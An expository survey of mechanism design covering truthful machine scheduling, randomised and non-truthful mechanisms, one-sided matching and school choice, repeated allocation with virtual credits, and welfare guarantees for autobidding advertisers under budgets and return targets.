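A designer assigns tasks to n machines, pays their owners, and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each machine has its own owner, who alone knows how long each task takes on it and counts that time as a cost. A machine that is quick at one task may be slow at another. The ratio here compares finishing times instead of welfare, so a mechanism with a factor of 3, or 1/3 as a fraction, may take three times as long as necessary.

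VCG minimises the total time worked. It gives each task to the machine with the lowest reported time and pays the owner the second-lowest report. Suppose there are three tasks, each of which takes Alice's machine 1 hour and Bob's or Carol's 1.1 hours. VCG gives all three to Alice, who finishes after 3 hours. With one task each, they would finish after 1.1 hours. As the difference in speed shrinks, the ratio of these finishing times approaches 3, and with n machines and n tasks it approaches n. The ratio can't exceed n, because VCG finishes no later than its total time worked, and that total is no more than the best schedule's, which is at most n times the best schedule's finishing time.

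Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced this problem in 1999 and conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has an approximation ratio below n. Over the next two decades, the proven lower bound rose slowly from 2 to 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. Their theorem covers even mechanisms with unlimited computing power, so the loss comes from truthfulness alone.

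The proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. Truthfulness implies that, with everything else fixed, either machine gets such a task if its time is below a limit that depends on the other machine's time.

1. Some machine has high thresholds. In the simplest case, Alice gets the task if her time is below c times Bob's, so Bob gets it if his time is below 1/c times hers. Since c + 1/c is at least 2, thresholds on average are at least as high as the rival's time. If every rival needs 1 hour, some machine's thresholds against the n − 1 others therefore add up to at least n − 1 hours.
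2. Let this machine be Alice's, and set her times just below these thresholds. Each threshold assumes that her other times stay fixed, so she might lose some tasks when they all change together. Most of the proof shows that, with enough copies of the tasks between each pair of machines, there is a choice of one task per rival for which she keeps them all.
3. Add a task of 1 hour that only Alice can do. She now works for about n hours, while the best schedule gives each rival one task and finishes after 1 hour.

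The worst case occurs only when one machine is competitive on every task. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* cites a result by Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Maria Kyropoulou that VCG's factor grows only like log n/log log n when processing times are random and satisfy certain independence and symmetry conditions.

### Randomising halves the factor

Randomised mechanisms can do better. In *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) constructed a universally truthful mechanism with a factor of about n/2. They also proved that no lottery over a discrete list of truthful mechanisms can achieve a factor below about n/12.

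*Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, by Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, by Wang, Xu and Zhang, closed most of this gap in November 2026. Both prove a lower bound of (n + 1)/2 on the factor, even for mechanisms that are only truthful in expectation, meaning that honesty maximises an owner's average payoff over the coin flips. With ten machines, randomising can therefore cut the factor from 10 to 5.5 at best. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives such a mechanism that reaches (n + 1)/2 exactly for seven or more machines.

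The limit comes from a similar arrangement. Alice has a 1-hour task that only she can do. She also shares one task with each of her n − 1 rivals, which takes 1 hour on either machine. The best schedule finishes after 1 hour. A mechanism that assigns each shared task separately ignores the owners' other work, so if it treats machines alike, it gives Alice each shared task half the time. She works for 1 + (n − 1)/2 hours on average. The hard part is proving that a truthful mechanism does no better by considering all the tasks together.

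A simple rule reaches the same factor when tasks can be split. Each machine gets a share of each task proportional to 1/(its time on that task)², with suitable payments. In the example with Alice, Bob and Carol, Alice does 38% of each task and finishes after 1.13 hours, almost as early as in the best schedule.

### Other scheduling rules in equilibrium

A designer could instead accept that owners misreport and look for a mechanism whose worst equilibrium is better than VCG's honest outcome. In *The Pareto Frontier of Inefficiency in Mechanism Design*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and Lazos (2020) ruled this out for deterministic mechanisms that always have a pure Nash equilibrium, by proving that every such mechanism has a price of anarchy of at least n.

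Suppose three people each own a machine, and there are nine tasks that each take 1 hour on any machine. In any equilibrium, at least one person, say Alice, gets three or more tasks. Now suppose the reports stay the same, but the true time of each task drops to zero on the machine that has it, except for three of Alice's tasks, which still take 1 hour everywhere. Nobody's own tasks take them longer than before, and nobody could do the other tasks any faster, so nobody has a new reason to change their report. The old reports are still an equilibrium, and Alice finishes after 3 hours. If each machine had one of those three tasks, everyone would finish after 1 hour.

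First-price rules reach this limit. Each task goes to the machine with the lowest report, and its owner receives the amount she reported. As in the first-price auction with known values, every pure equilibrium gives each task to the fastest machine. The price of anarchy is therefore n. The price of stability is also n, because in the example with 1 and 1.1 hours every equilibrium gives Alice all three tasks.

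Second-price rules, which are VCG in this setting, have the same kind of bad equilibria as the second-price auction. Very low reports play the role of overbids, so any machine can end up with any task. The price of anarchy is therefore unbounded, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove the same for every truthful mechanism. The best schedule is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

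Between the two lies a family of rules that pay the winner the second-lowest report, up to a cap of α times her own report. A cap of 1 gives the first-price rule, and no cap gives the second-price rule. In equilibrium, a task can go to any machine that takes at most α times as long as the fastest one, and to no other. With n machines, the price of anarchy is (n − 1)α + 1 and the price of stability is (n − 1)/α + 1. For three machines:

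| Cap α | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first-price) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.5 |
| None (second-price) | unlimited | 1 |

In the example with 1 and 1.1 hours, a cap of 2 makes the balanced schedule an equilibrium. For the task that should go to Bob, he reports 1 hour, and Alice and Carol report 1.1. Bob receives 1.1, which equals the time the task takes him, and would lose the task if he reported more than 1.1. Alice could win only by reporting 1 or less, and she would then receive at most 1 for an hour's work. But giving Bob all three tasks is also an equilibrium, and it takes 3.3 hours.

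The 5 in the table comes from cases like this one. Suppose Alice needs 2 hours for each of two tasks that Bob and Carol could do in 1 hour each, and 1 hour for a third task that only she can do. She may end up with all three and work for 5 hours, although the three of them could finish in 1 hour by taking one task each.

No rule that treats each task separately and all machines alike can improve on this trade-off. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove a weaker limit for mechanisms in general. For three machines, that limit does not rule out a price of anarchy of 5 with a price of stability of 1.4, but whether any mechanism achieves both values is an open question.

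The low prices of stability depend on Bob reporting less than his true time, which is a weakly dominated strategy under the second-price rule. If owners avoid weakly dominated reports, they report honestly, and the factor of n returns.

The limit of n also applies only to deterministic mechanisms with payments, so it doesn't rule out a randomised non-truthful mechanism that beats (n + 1)/2. When the designer can't pay the owners, non-truthful mechanisms do have the advantage, a result Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues credit to Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou.

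### Random priority and probabilistic serial

The second problem is assigning items without payments. For example, a school assigns n places to n students, or a hospital assigns n shifts to n doctors, and each person gets exactly one. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) scales each person's values to add up to 1, since no mechanism has a useful guarantee otherwise. The scaling treats everyone as having the same total at stake, which may be false.

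Suppose three people have these values for items A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The best assignment gives A to Bob, B to Alice and C to Carol, for a welfare of 1.58.

Random priority is a serial dictatorship with a random order, in which each person in turn takes her favourite of the remaining items. Ranking the items honestly is a dominant strategy, because a person's ranking affects only which of the remaining items she gets on her turn. Over the six possible orders, Alice gets A half the time, B a sixth of the time and C a third of the time.

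Probabilistic serial treats each item as a cake. Each person eats at the same speed, starting with her favourite and moving to the next one on her list when a cake runs out. The share of a cake that she eats is her probability of getting that item. *The Price of Anarchy of the Asymmetric One-Sided Allocation Problem* describes it as the most studied mechanism for this problem since Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced it in 2001.

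If everyone is honest, Alice and Bob finish A together after half the time, while Carol eats half of B. All three then share the rest of B, followed by C. In this example, the probabilities are the same as under random priority.

But Alice can now do better by ranking B first. She and Carol finish B after half the time, while Bob eats half of A. Alice then shares the rest of A with Bob. Her chance of getting A falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but her chance of getting B rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The same lie would hurt her under random priority.

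| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone honest | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| Probabilistic serial, Alice ranks B first | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The second row is an equilibrium with 93% of the optimal welfare, compared with 85% under honest play. Alice's lie raises welfare because she is almost indifferent between A and B, which an honest ranking doesn't show.

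### The square-root limit

This gain disappears in the worst case. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that no mechanism guarantees more than a share of order 1/√n of the optimal welfare at equilibrium, even if agents report numerical values and the mechanism randomises. Like the scheduling argument, their proof changes the true values without disturbing the equilibrium.

Suppose 100 people are split into ten groups of ten. Everyone in group 1 values all items equally except item 1, which they like very slightly more. Everyone in group 2 likes item 2 slightly more, and so on. There is only one copy of each item, so in any equilibrium each group has a member who gets the group's item at most 10% of the time. Now suppose these ten people instead value their group's item at 1 and all other items at 0. They were already maximizing their chance of getting that item, so the equilibrium is unchanged.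 Together they now contribute at most 1 to welfare, and the other 90 people contribute about 0.01 each, or 0.9 in total. Giving the ten people their items would raise welfare to about 10.9, so the equilibrium achieves at most about 17% of the optimal welfare.

Both rules match the limit up to a constant factor. For probabilistic serial, let W be the best possible welfare.

1. Anyone who eats honestly gets at least the average value of the items, 1/n. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at least 1.
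2. The jth item to run out lasts until at least time j/n, because by then people have eaten j whole items.
3. The person who gets this item in the best assignment could put it first on her list. Christodoulou and colleagues show that it would still last at least a quarter as long, so in equilibrium she gets at least j/(4n) of its value.
4. Values are at most 1, so these amounts add up to at least W²/(8n).

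Welfare is at least the larger of 1 and W²/(8n), which is always at least 1/√(8n) of W. With 100 people, this guarantees 3.5%.

Random priority keeps its guarantee for honest play in every equilibrium, because people still take the best item left on their turn. The second-price auction, by contrast, loses its guarantee at dishonest equilibria. *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) proves that honest play under random priority achieves a share of the optimal welfare of order 1/√n, and that no truthful-in-expectation mechanism achieves a better order. So in the worst case, neither dropping truthfulness nor asking people for more than a ranking improves the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

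Choosing the best equilibrium rarely helps. Suppose ten of 100 people each want a different item and value it at 1, while the other 90 value each of these ten items at 0.1 and the rest at 0. Under both rules, each of the 90 can secure at least a 10% chance of getting one of the ten items, so they take at least nine of them on average. Every equilibrium therefore has an expected welfare of at most 1.9 out of a possible 10. The same holds for any mechanism in which people can secure at least the expected value of a uniformly random item. A mechanism that lets one randomly chosen person dictate the assignment is not subject to this limit and has a constant price of stability, but its price of anarchy is of order 1/n.

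### The Boston mechanism

Worst-case results don't rule out that a manipulable mechanism does better on the preferences people actually have. The best-known evidence comes from school choice. Under deferred acceptance, students apply in order of preference and schools hold places provisionally, so a later applicant with higher priority can displace an earlier one. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for students. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first gives its places to students who rank it first, and these assignments are final. A student who ranks a popular school first and loses the lottery may find her second choice full.

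Suppose three schools have one place each and no priorities, so a lottery breaks ties. Alice and Bob value school A at 0.90 and B at 0.10, and Carol values A at 0.55 and B at 0.45. Nobody values C. If all three rank the schools honestly, deferred acceptance gives each student an equal chance at each school, for an expected value of 0.33. In an equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, Carol ranks B first and gets it for certain, while Alice and Bob each get A with probability 1/2. Each student's expected value is then 0.45, and total welfare is 1.35, the highest possible.

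Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda proved a general version in 2011. Suppose all students rank the schools in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another, and schools have no priorities. Then in every symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, every student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. To see why, suppose a student picks her list at random, choosing each list as often as the student population submits it in equilibrium. Her chance at each school is then the average student's chance, which is what deferred acceptance gives her, so her equilibrium list must do at least as well.

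The replies concern the conditions:

- **Priorities.** Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez had shown in 2006 that if schools rank all students strictly and students know each other's preferences, no equilibrium of the Boston mechanism is better for any student than honest deferred acceptance. Peter Troyan showed in 2012 that with priorities, some students can lose from the Boston mechanism even when everyone ranks the schools alike, though it still does better on average before students know their priorities and values.
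- **Unsophisticated families.** Parag Pathak and Sönmez showed in 2008 that students who rank honestly under the Boston mechanism can lose places to students who play strategically.
- **Wrong beliefs.** Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families in New Haven, Connecticut, and found in 2020 that many misjudged their chances. With these mistakes, deferred acceptance gave higher welfare than the city's manipulable mechanism. If families had judged their chances correctly, the comparison would have gone the other way.

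The New Haven result seems the most important for policy, because it traces the disagreement to how well families predict each other's behaviour, which researchers can measure. The Boston mechanism's advantage depends on those predictions, and deferred acceptance does not need them.

### Repeated allocation with virtual credits

Assigning the same resource many times gives people a way to show how strongly they want it. Suppose two laboratories share a microscope that only one can use each day. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, analyses a simple scheme in which each laboratory starts with a budget of virtual credits and bids every day. The highest bidder gets the microscope and loses the credits it bid. Credits are worth nothing at the end, so spending them only reduces a laboratory's chances of winning on later days.

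Each player can secure a certain average payoff per round, which Csóka calls the fair floor, whatever the others do and even if they collude. For a player with a share α of the credits, it is

φ(α) = ∫ Q(u) · u^(1/α − 1) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is her value at rank u in her own distribution, so Q(0.5) is her median. With n equal budgets, this is 1/n of the average highest value among n independent draws from her distribution. Suppose a laboratory urgently needs the microscope on 10% of days and has no use for it otherwise. With two equal budgets, the floor gives it the microscope on 95% of its urgent days. Taking turns would give it half of them.

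The first-price rule matters to this guarantee because, when a player loses, the winning rival pays exactly the highest rival bid. The rivals together are therefore as strong as a single opponent with their combined budget. Under a second-price rule, the rivals' total spending would also depend on how they bid against each other. With bounded values, the total shortfall from the floor over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, so the shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows.

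In equilibrium, every player gets at least what she could secure, which in the limit is at least her floor. Csóka combines this with a theorem that no allocation rule can give every player more than 1.283 times her floor, so no allocation can improve every player's equilibrium payoff by a factor of more than 1.283. This bound gives a Pareto version of the price of anarchy of about 78% (1/1.283), without adding up values that have no common unit.

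The mechanism has no dominant strategies, but a player can secure her floor knowing only her own distribution, without any beliefs about rivals. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) describes a related mechanism with the same kind of floor, in which each player reports her distribution to the designer; with virtual credits, she only bids. The analysis of virtual credits assumes that values are independent from day to day and between players, so it would not cover a laboratory whose urgent projects last for weeks.

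The Pareto ratio is also much easier to satisfy than a ratio of total welfare, so 1.283 does not contradict the square-root limit for assigning items once. Giving one laboratory the microscope every day would achieve the best possible ratio, 1, because no allocation could make that laboratory better off, even though the other would get nothing. Csóka treats the individual floors, which rule out such outcomes, as the more fundamental result.

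## Automated bidders with spending targets

Many online advertisers try to get as much as they can within a spending limit. An advertiser gives a program her goal and limit, and the program bids for her in every auction. Researchers call this autobidding.

Automated bidders commonly face two kinds of limit. A budget caps total payments, and a return target requires a minimum value per dollar spent, as when a florist asks for at least $4 of sales per dollar of advertising. Within these limits, the typical program maximises total value, regardless of how much money is left over.

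Dividing each value by the required return simplifies the second limit. If the florist expects $40 of sales from an ad, the ad is then worth 10 to her, and she meets her target exactly when her total payments do not exceed her total value. All values below are scaled this way.

### Why bidding one's value stops being dominant

Suppose two second-price auctions run at once. The first ad slot is worth 10 to Alice, and the highest rival bid is 2. The second is worth 4 to her, and Bob bids his value of 9. If Alice's program bids her values, it wins only the first slot and pays 2. If it bids 2.5 times her values, it wins both slots, which are worth 14 to her, and pays 11, which meets her target.

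A bidder who cares about profit would never buy the second slot, which costs 5 more than it is worth. Alice's program covers that loss with the 8 it saved on the first slot. Welfare falls from 19 to 14. If Bob bid 13, winning both slots would cost 15 and break the target, so the program's best bids depend on what rivals do. No bid is therefore dominant, and the second-price auction no longer guarantees full welfare.

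Under the second-price rule, the winner's bid still doesn't affect the price, so the program in effect faces a list of slots with fixed prices. It should buy those with the most value per dollar until a limit binds, which it can do by bidding the same multiple of its value for every slot. For example, a multiplier of 2.5 wins the slots that offer more than 40 cents of value per dollar. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proves that a bidding formula of this kind is optimal, up to a few slots, if and only if the auction is truthful for profit-maximisers. A tight budget can push the multiplier below 1, but a return target alone never does, because a program that bids at most its values always meets the target.

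### Liquid welfare

Ordinary welfare is a poor measure when bidders have budgets. Suppose Carol values a slot at 1,000 but has only 1 to spend, while Dan values it at 10 and has 10 to spend. Ordinary welfare is highest if Carol wins. But a bidder who values the slot at 1 could also claim to value it at 1,000, and the auction could not use payments to distinguish that bidder from Carol, because both would pay at most 1.

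Liquid welfare, which Shahar Dobzinski and Renato Paes Leme introduced in 2014, counts for each bidder the smaller of her budget and her value divided by her required return. It is the most that a seller who knew every bidder's value and limits could charge for the allocation. In the example, the slot counts as 1 if Carol gets it and as 10 if Dan does. For bidders with only a return target, liquid welfare equals ordinary welfare with each value divided by the bidder's required return. A drawback is that the measure gives more weight to people with more money, but *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers use it because no good guarantee for ordinary welfare is possible when bidders face such limits.

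### Why second-price auctions keep half

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove that when all advertisers use such programs, second-price auctions achieve at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter version of the argument for bidders who have only return targets. This version assumes that no program bids below value, since doing so is a dominated strategy here.

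1. Take any slot and the bidder who values it most. If she wins it, the slot adds as much to actual welfare as to the best possible welfare.
2. If she loses, the winner pays at least her bid, which is at least her value. The revenue from this slot is then at least what the slot adds to the best possible welfare.
3. Summed over all slots, welfare plus revenue is therefore at least the best possible welfare.
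4. Nobody pays more in total than her total value, so revenue is at most welfare. Welfare is therefore at least half of the best possible.

The argument requires only that programs meet their targets and avoid dominated bids, so it holds even if they have not reached an equilibrium. It also extends to bidders with budgets, because a bidder who has spent her whole budget already contributes as much to liquid welfare as she could in any allocation, and the others still bid at least their values.

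The following example comes close to the bound. Alice values one slot at 1.01 and another at 99, while Bob values the first at 100 and the second at 0. The best allocation gives Bob the first and Alice the second, for a welfare of 199. Suppose Bob bids his value and Alice bids 101 times hers, so she bids 102.01 on the first slot. She wins both slots and pays 100 for a total value of 100.01, so she meets her target. Bob would have to pay 102.01 to win the first slot, which he values at 100. Welfare is 50.3% of the best possible.

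This example also has an efficient Nash equilibrium, in which Alice bids her values and Bob bids 101 on the first slot. Alice cannot afford to outbid him. But her program leaves 99 of permitted spending unused, even though raising its bids would cost it nothing. In 2024, Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang proposed a definition, the autobidding equilibrium, that excludes such behaviour. Each program chooses one multiplier of at least 1, which must equal a high cap unless the program's payments already equal its value. In the example, only the wasteful outcome meets this definition.

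### Other auction formats

Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, prove that first-price auctions also guarantee exactly half of the best possible welfare when bidders have only return targets. A program can always meet its target by bidding its values, so in equilibrium it does at least as well as it would with those bids. In any auction where the bidder with the highest value would still lose after bidding that value, the price is already at least that high. Welfare plus revenue is therefore again at least the best possible welfare.

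The example with Alice and Bob works here too. Alice bids almost nothing on the second slot, where she has no competition, and 100 on the first, with ties going to her. She could not do this if her program had to use the same multiplier for both slots. In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids m times her value pays m times her value when she wins, so the target limits m to 1. Everybody then bids her value, and the outcome is efficient.

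GSP can do far worse. Suppose the top slot brings 1 click and the second 0.01, and Bob values a click at 100 and Alice at 1. Alice bids 102 and Bob bids 0, so Alice gets the top slot for free and Bob gets the second, which is worth 1 to him. Bob doesn't outbid Alice because he would have to pay 102 for a slot worth 100 to him. Welfare is 2 out of a possible 100.01, and more extreme numbers push this fraction towards 0.

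A second-price auction has similar equilibria, but Bob's bid of 0 is dominated there. In GSP, a program may have good reason to bid low, because a lower slot at a lower price leaves more money for other auctions. Deng and colleagues prove that the guarantee for GSP is 0 even if nobody plays a dominated strategy. The guarantee improves when click rates fall more gradually from one slot to the next.

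*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves a guarantee of one half for both GSP and VCG, even when a shop can win several slots on a page with different products. It uses Li and Tang's definition, so Bob has to bid at least 100. Alice then pays at least 100 for the top slot, which she can afford only if her value elsewhere exceeds what she pays there.

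Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about the software. Deng and colleagues let a program choose every bid separately, while Dütting and colleagues require one multiplier for all bids and do not consider whether the program could do better without that restriction. In GSP it sometimes could. A platform can enforce the restriction if it runs all the bidding software itself, but it has less control over programs that outside companies write.

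| Format, with return targets only | How programs may bid | Guaranteed share of the best liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price or VCG | Any undominated bids | 50% |
| First-price | Any bids | 50% |
| First-price | One multiplier | 100% |
| GSP | Any undominated bids | 0 |
| GSP | One multiplier of at least 1 | 50% |

Budgets break the first-price auction's guarantee of one half. Suppose ten advertisers each have a budget of 1 and value a single slot at 10. If one of them gets the slot, liquid welfare is 1. If each gets it with probability one tenth, each has an expected value of 1 and liquid welfare is 10. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) shows that with n bidders the best randomised allocation can have up to n times the liquid welfare of the best deterministic one. An auction that gives each slot to its highest bidder cannot close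 this gap. The guarantee returns if no single slot is worth more to a bidder than her budget, which is realistic for advertising.

### Can a better auction beat one half?

Liaw and colleagues show that no deterministic auction, truthful or not, can guarantee more than half of the optimal welfare. They assume that the highest bidder wins, that prices never fall when bids rise, and that the price grows without limit as both bids do. Let P be the price when two bidders both bid a very large amount B.

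- Alice values the first slot at slightly more than P, and Bob doesn't want it. She wins it with a small bid at a small price.
- Bob values the second slot at just under P, and it is worth almost nothing to Alice. She bids B on it, pays at most P, and still meets her target because of the first slot.
- Bob could win the second slot only by bidding at least B, and he would then pay at least P, which is more than his value.

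Welfare is about P when it could be about 2P, whatever the payment rule.

Randomising improves the welfare guarantee when there are two bidders. In the randomised first-price auction of Liaw and colleagues, a bidder wins for certain only if her bid is at least a fixed factor α times her rival's. If her bid is β times her rival's, with β between 1/α and α, she wins with probability ½(1 + ln β/ln α). The winner pays her bid. With α = 4, a bid twice as high as the rival's wins 75% of the time, so Alice can no longer shut Bob out by bidding slightly more. With a suitable α, the auction guarantees 1/1.8, or 55.6%, of the best welfare. A truthful randomised auction by Aranyak Mehta had reached 1/1.89, or 52.9%, so giving up truthfulness improves the guarantee slightly here.

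The gain disappears in large markets. For any auction that treats bidders alike and whose prices are not capped, Liaw and colleagues construct examples with 2k bidders in which an approximate equilibrium achieves only about (k + 2)/(2k + 2) of the best possible welfare, which is 54.5% for 20 bidders and 50.5% for 200. It is not yet known whether some randomised auction beats one half for every fixed number of bidders.

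These limits apply to auctions that use only the bids. A platform that predicts how likely an ad is to produce a sale often knows the values fairly well and can use its predictions to set minimum prices. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025) prove in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* that if each minimum price is at least a fraction η of the highest value for the slot, first-price auctions guarantee 1/(2 − η) of the best possible welfare, or 83% for η = 0.8.

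### Profit-maximisers with budgets

Other advertisers want to maximise profit (value minus payment) within a budget. The welfare guarantee is lower when a market contains both types than when it contains only one. Simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee 63.2% of the optimal welfare if everybody maximises profit, 50% if everybody maximises value under a return target, and 45.7% if the market contains both.

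Kroll and colleagues developed a general method for profit-maximisers with budgets. The usual smoothness proof fails for such bidders because they may not be able to afford the deviation it relies on. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and has a budget of 4, while the deviation may cost her as much as 10. Kroll and colleagues have her deviate 40% of the time and otherwise stay out, so she pays at most 4 on average. The guarantee then applies to her liquid value of 4.

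For the first-price auction, the deviation is a random bid as before, but with an adjustable weight μ. It earns at least λ·v − μ·q against a highest rival bid of q, where λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)). Setting μ = 1 gives the earlier λ of 1 − 1/e. For each bidder, let V be her liquid value in the best allocation, L her liquid welfare in equilibrium, P her average payment, and C the average highest rival bids on the items she should get. These numbers satisfy four conditions:

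1. If her equilibrium value is at least her budget, then L equals her budget, so L ≥ V.
2. Otherwise, since she gains nothing by deviating, L ≥ λV − μC + P.
3. She never pays more on average than her liquid welfare, so P ≤ L.
4. Summed over all bidders, the C's are at most the P's, because the winning bids are the seller's revenue.

The smallest total L that satisfies all four conditions is the solution of a linear program, and it is a lower bound on the liquid welfare of every coarse correlated equilibrium. Setting μ = 0.543 gives λ = 0.457, so λ + μ = 1. Adding up the conditions then shows that the V's total at most 1/λ times the L's, so equilibrium liquid welfare is at least 45.7% of the best possible. Without budgets, the first condition never applies, μ can be 1, and the bound is the familiar 63.2%.

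The same program with different deviations handles other auction formats. The table gives guarantees for coarse correlated equilibria with known values. The guarantees for second-price, uniform-price and GSP auctions assume that bidders do not overbid on average.

| Format | With budgets | Without budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price item auctions, XOS | 45.7% | 63.2% |
| First-price item auctions, subadditive | 33.3% to 45.7% | 50% |
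| Second-price item auctions, XOS | 50% | 50% |
| Discriminatory auction, one price and quantity | 45.7% | 63.2% |
| Uniform price auction, one price and quantity | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Generalized first-price auction | 45.7% | 63.2% |
| GSP | 38.7% | 43.3% |

Every bound given as a single figure is tight. Budgets do not worsen the price of anarchy of the second-price and uniform-price auctions, but they eliminate the first-price auction's advantage over both.

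VCG is not clearly better here either. Kroll and colleagues cite a proof that, with budgets, VCG's worst pure equilibrium for advertising positions reaches half of the best liquid welfare, the same as GSP's. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, mention a truthful mechanism for budgeted buyers by Dobzinski and Paes Leme, which guarantees half of the best liquid welfare when selling a single divisible good.

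Advertisers may also misstate the limits they give to their software. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, study a game in which advertisers choose these limits. Every pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the best liquid welfare, and mixed and Bayes-Nash equilibria achieve at least a quarter. These results depend on advertisers being able to set a budget. If they can state only a return target or a value per click, the share can fall in inverse proportion to the number of advertisers.

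### One multiplier for profit-maximisers

Limiting bidding programs to one multiplier makes first-price auctions efficient when bidders maximise value under return targets. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) show that the same limit improves efficiency much less when bidders maximise profit, even if they have no budgets.

An equilibrium without randomised bids may not exist, even with two bidders and two slots. Suppose Alice values both slots at 1, and Bob values only the second, at 0.8. Alice's multiplier sets her price on both slots. At a multiplier of 1/2 she would earn 1 from winning both, the same as she would earn by bidding 0 and winning only the first. She therefore never bids more than 1/2, and Bob is always willing to outbid her. Once his bid reaches 1/2, she drops hers to 0, he lowers his to almost nothing, and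 she raises hers again.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, although fast algorithms exist if the number of bidders or the number of items is fixed. Any equilibrium that exists achieves at least 63.2% of the best possible welfare, and the price of stability is also 63.2%.

### How hard it is to find a good equilibrium

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that it is computationally intractable to find an equilibrium much better than the worst one in second-price auctions with return targets. This holds even for a platform that runs everyone's bidding software. Any autobidding equilibrium achieves at least half the welfare of the best one, but finding one guaranteed to achieve any fixed share above half is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to decide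 whether an equilibrium exists that achieves noticeably more than half of the best possible welfare.

The proof turns a hard puzzle into an advertising market. The puzzle asks for labels on the points of a network that satisfy a rule on every connection. High and low multipliers stand for true and false, and each connection has its own bidder. If the labels satisfy the connection's rule, its bidder pays a high price for an item she wants and has no slack in her spending target. If they do not, she gets the item almost free and uses the slack to take another item from someone who values it far more, as Alice did with Bob's slot. Welfare is therefore about twice as high when the labels satisfy every rule as when they satisfy almost none. Finding some equilibrium is easy in these markets, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding one with high welfare.

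In other markets, finding any equilibrium can be hard. Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, prove that computing even a rough approximation of an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in a single GSP auction. This holds even if every product gets a slot and all slots bring the same number of clicks, so that the ranking affects only the payments.

In first-price auctions, if each budgeted bidder's multiplier adjusts until she either spends her budget or bids her full values, the result is a first-price pacing equilibrium. This equilibrium is always unique, and a standard convex program can compute it. It earns at least half of the revenue that the seller could get by charging different buyers different prices. The NP-completeness result for bidders who choose their multipliers strategically does not apply here, because this is a market equilibrium,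 in which bidders take prices as given.

In practice, programs adjust their multipliers over time, and the multipliers may never settle. Renato Paes Leme and co-authors found in 2024 that two simple programs can end up in either of two stable equilibria, depending on where they start, and that three can cycle forever. The learning algorithm in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) raises or lowers its multiplier after each auction according to how much spending room is left, and it always stays within the advertiser's limits. If all bidders use it, average liquid welfare is still at least half of the best possible, even if the multipliers never settle.
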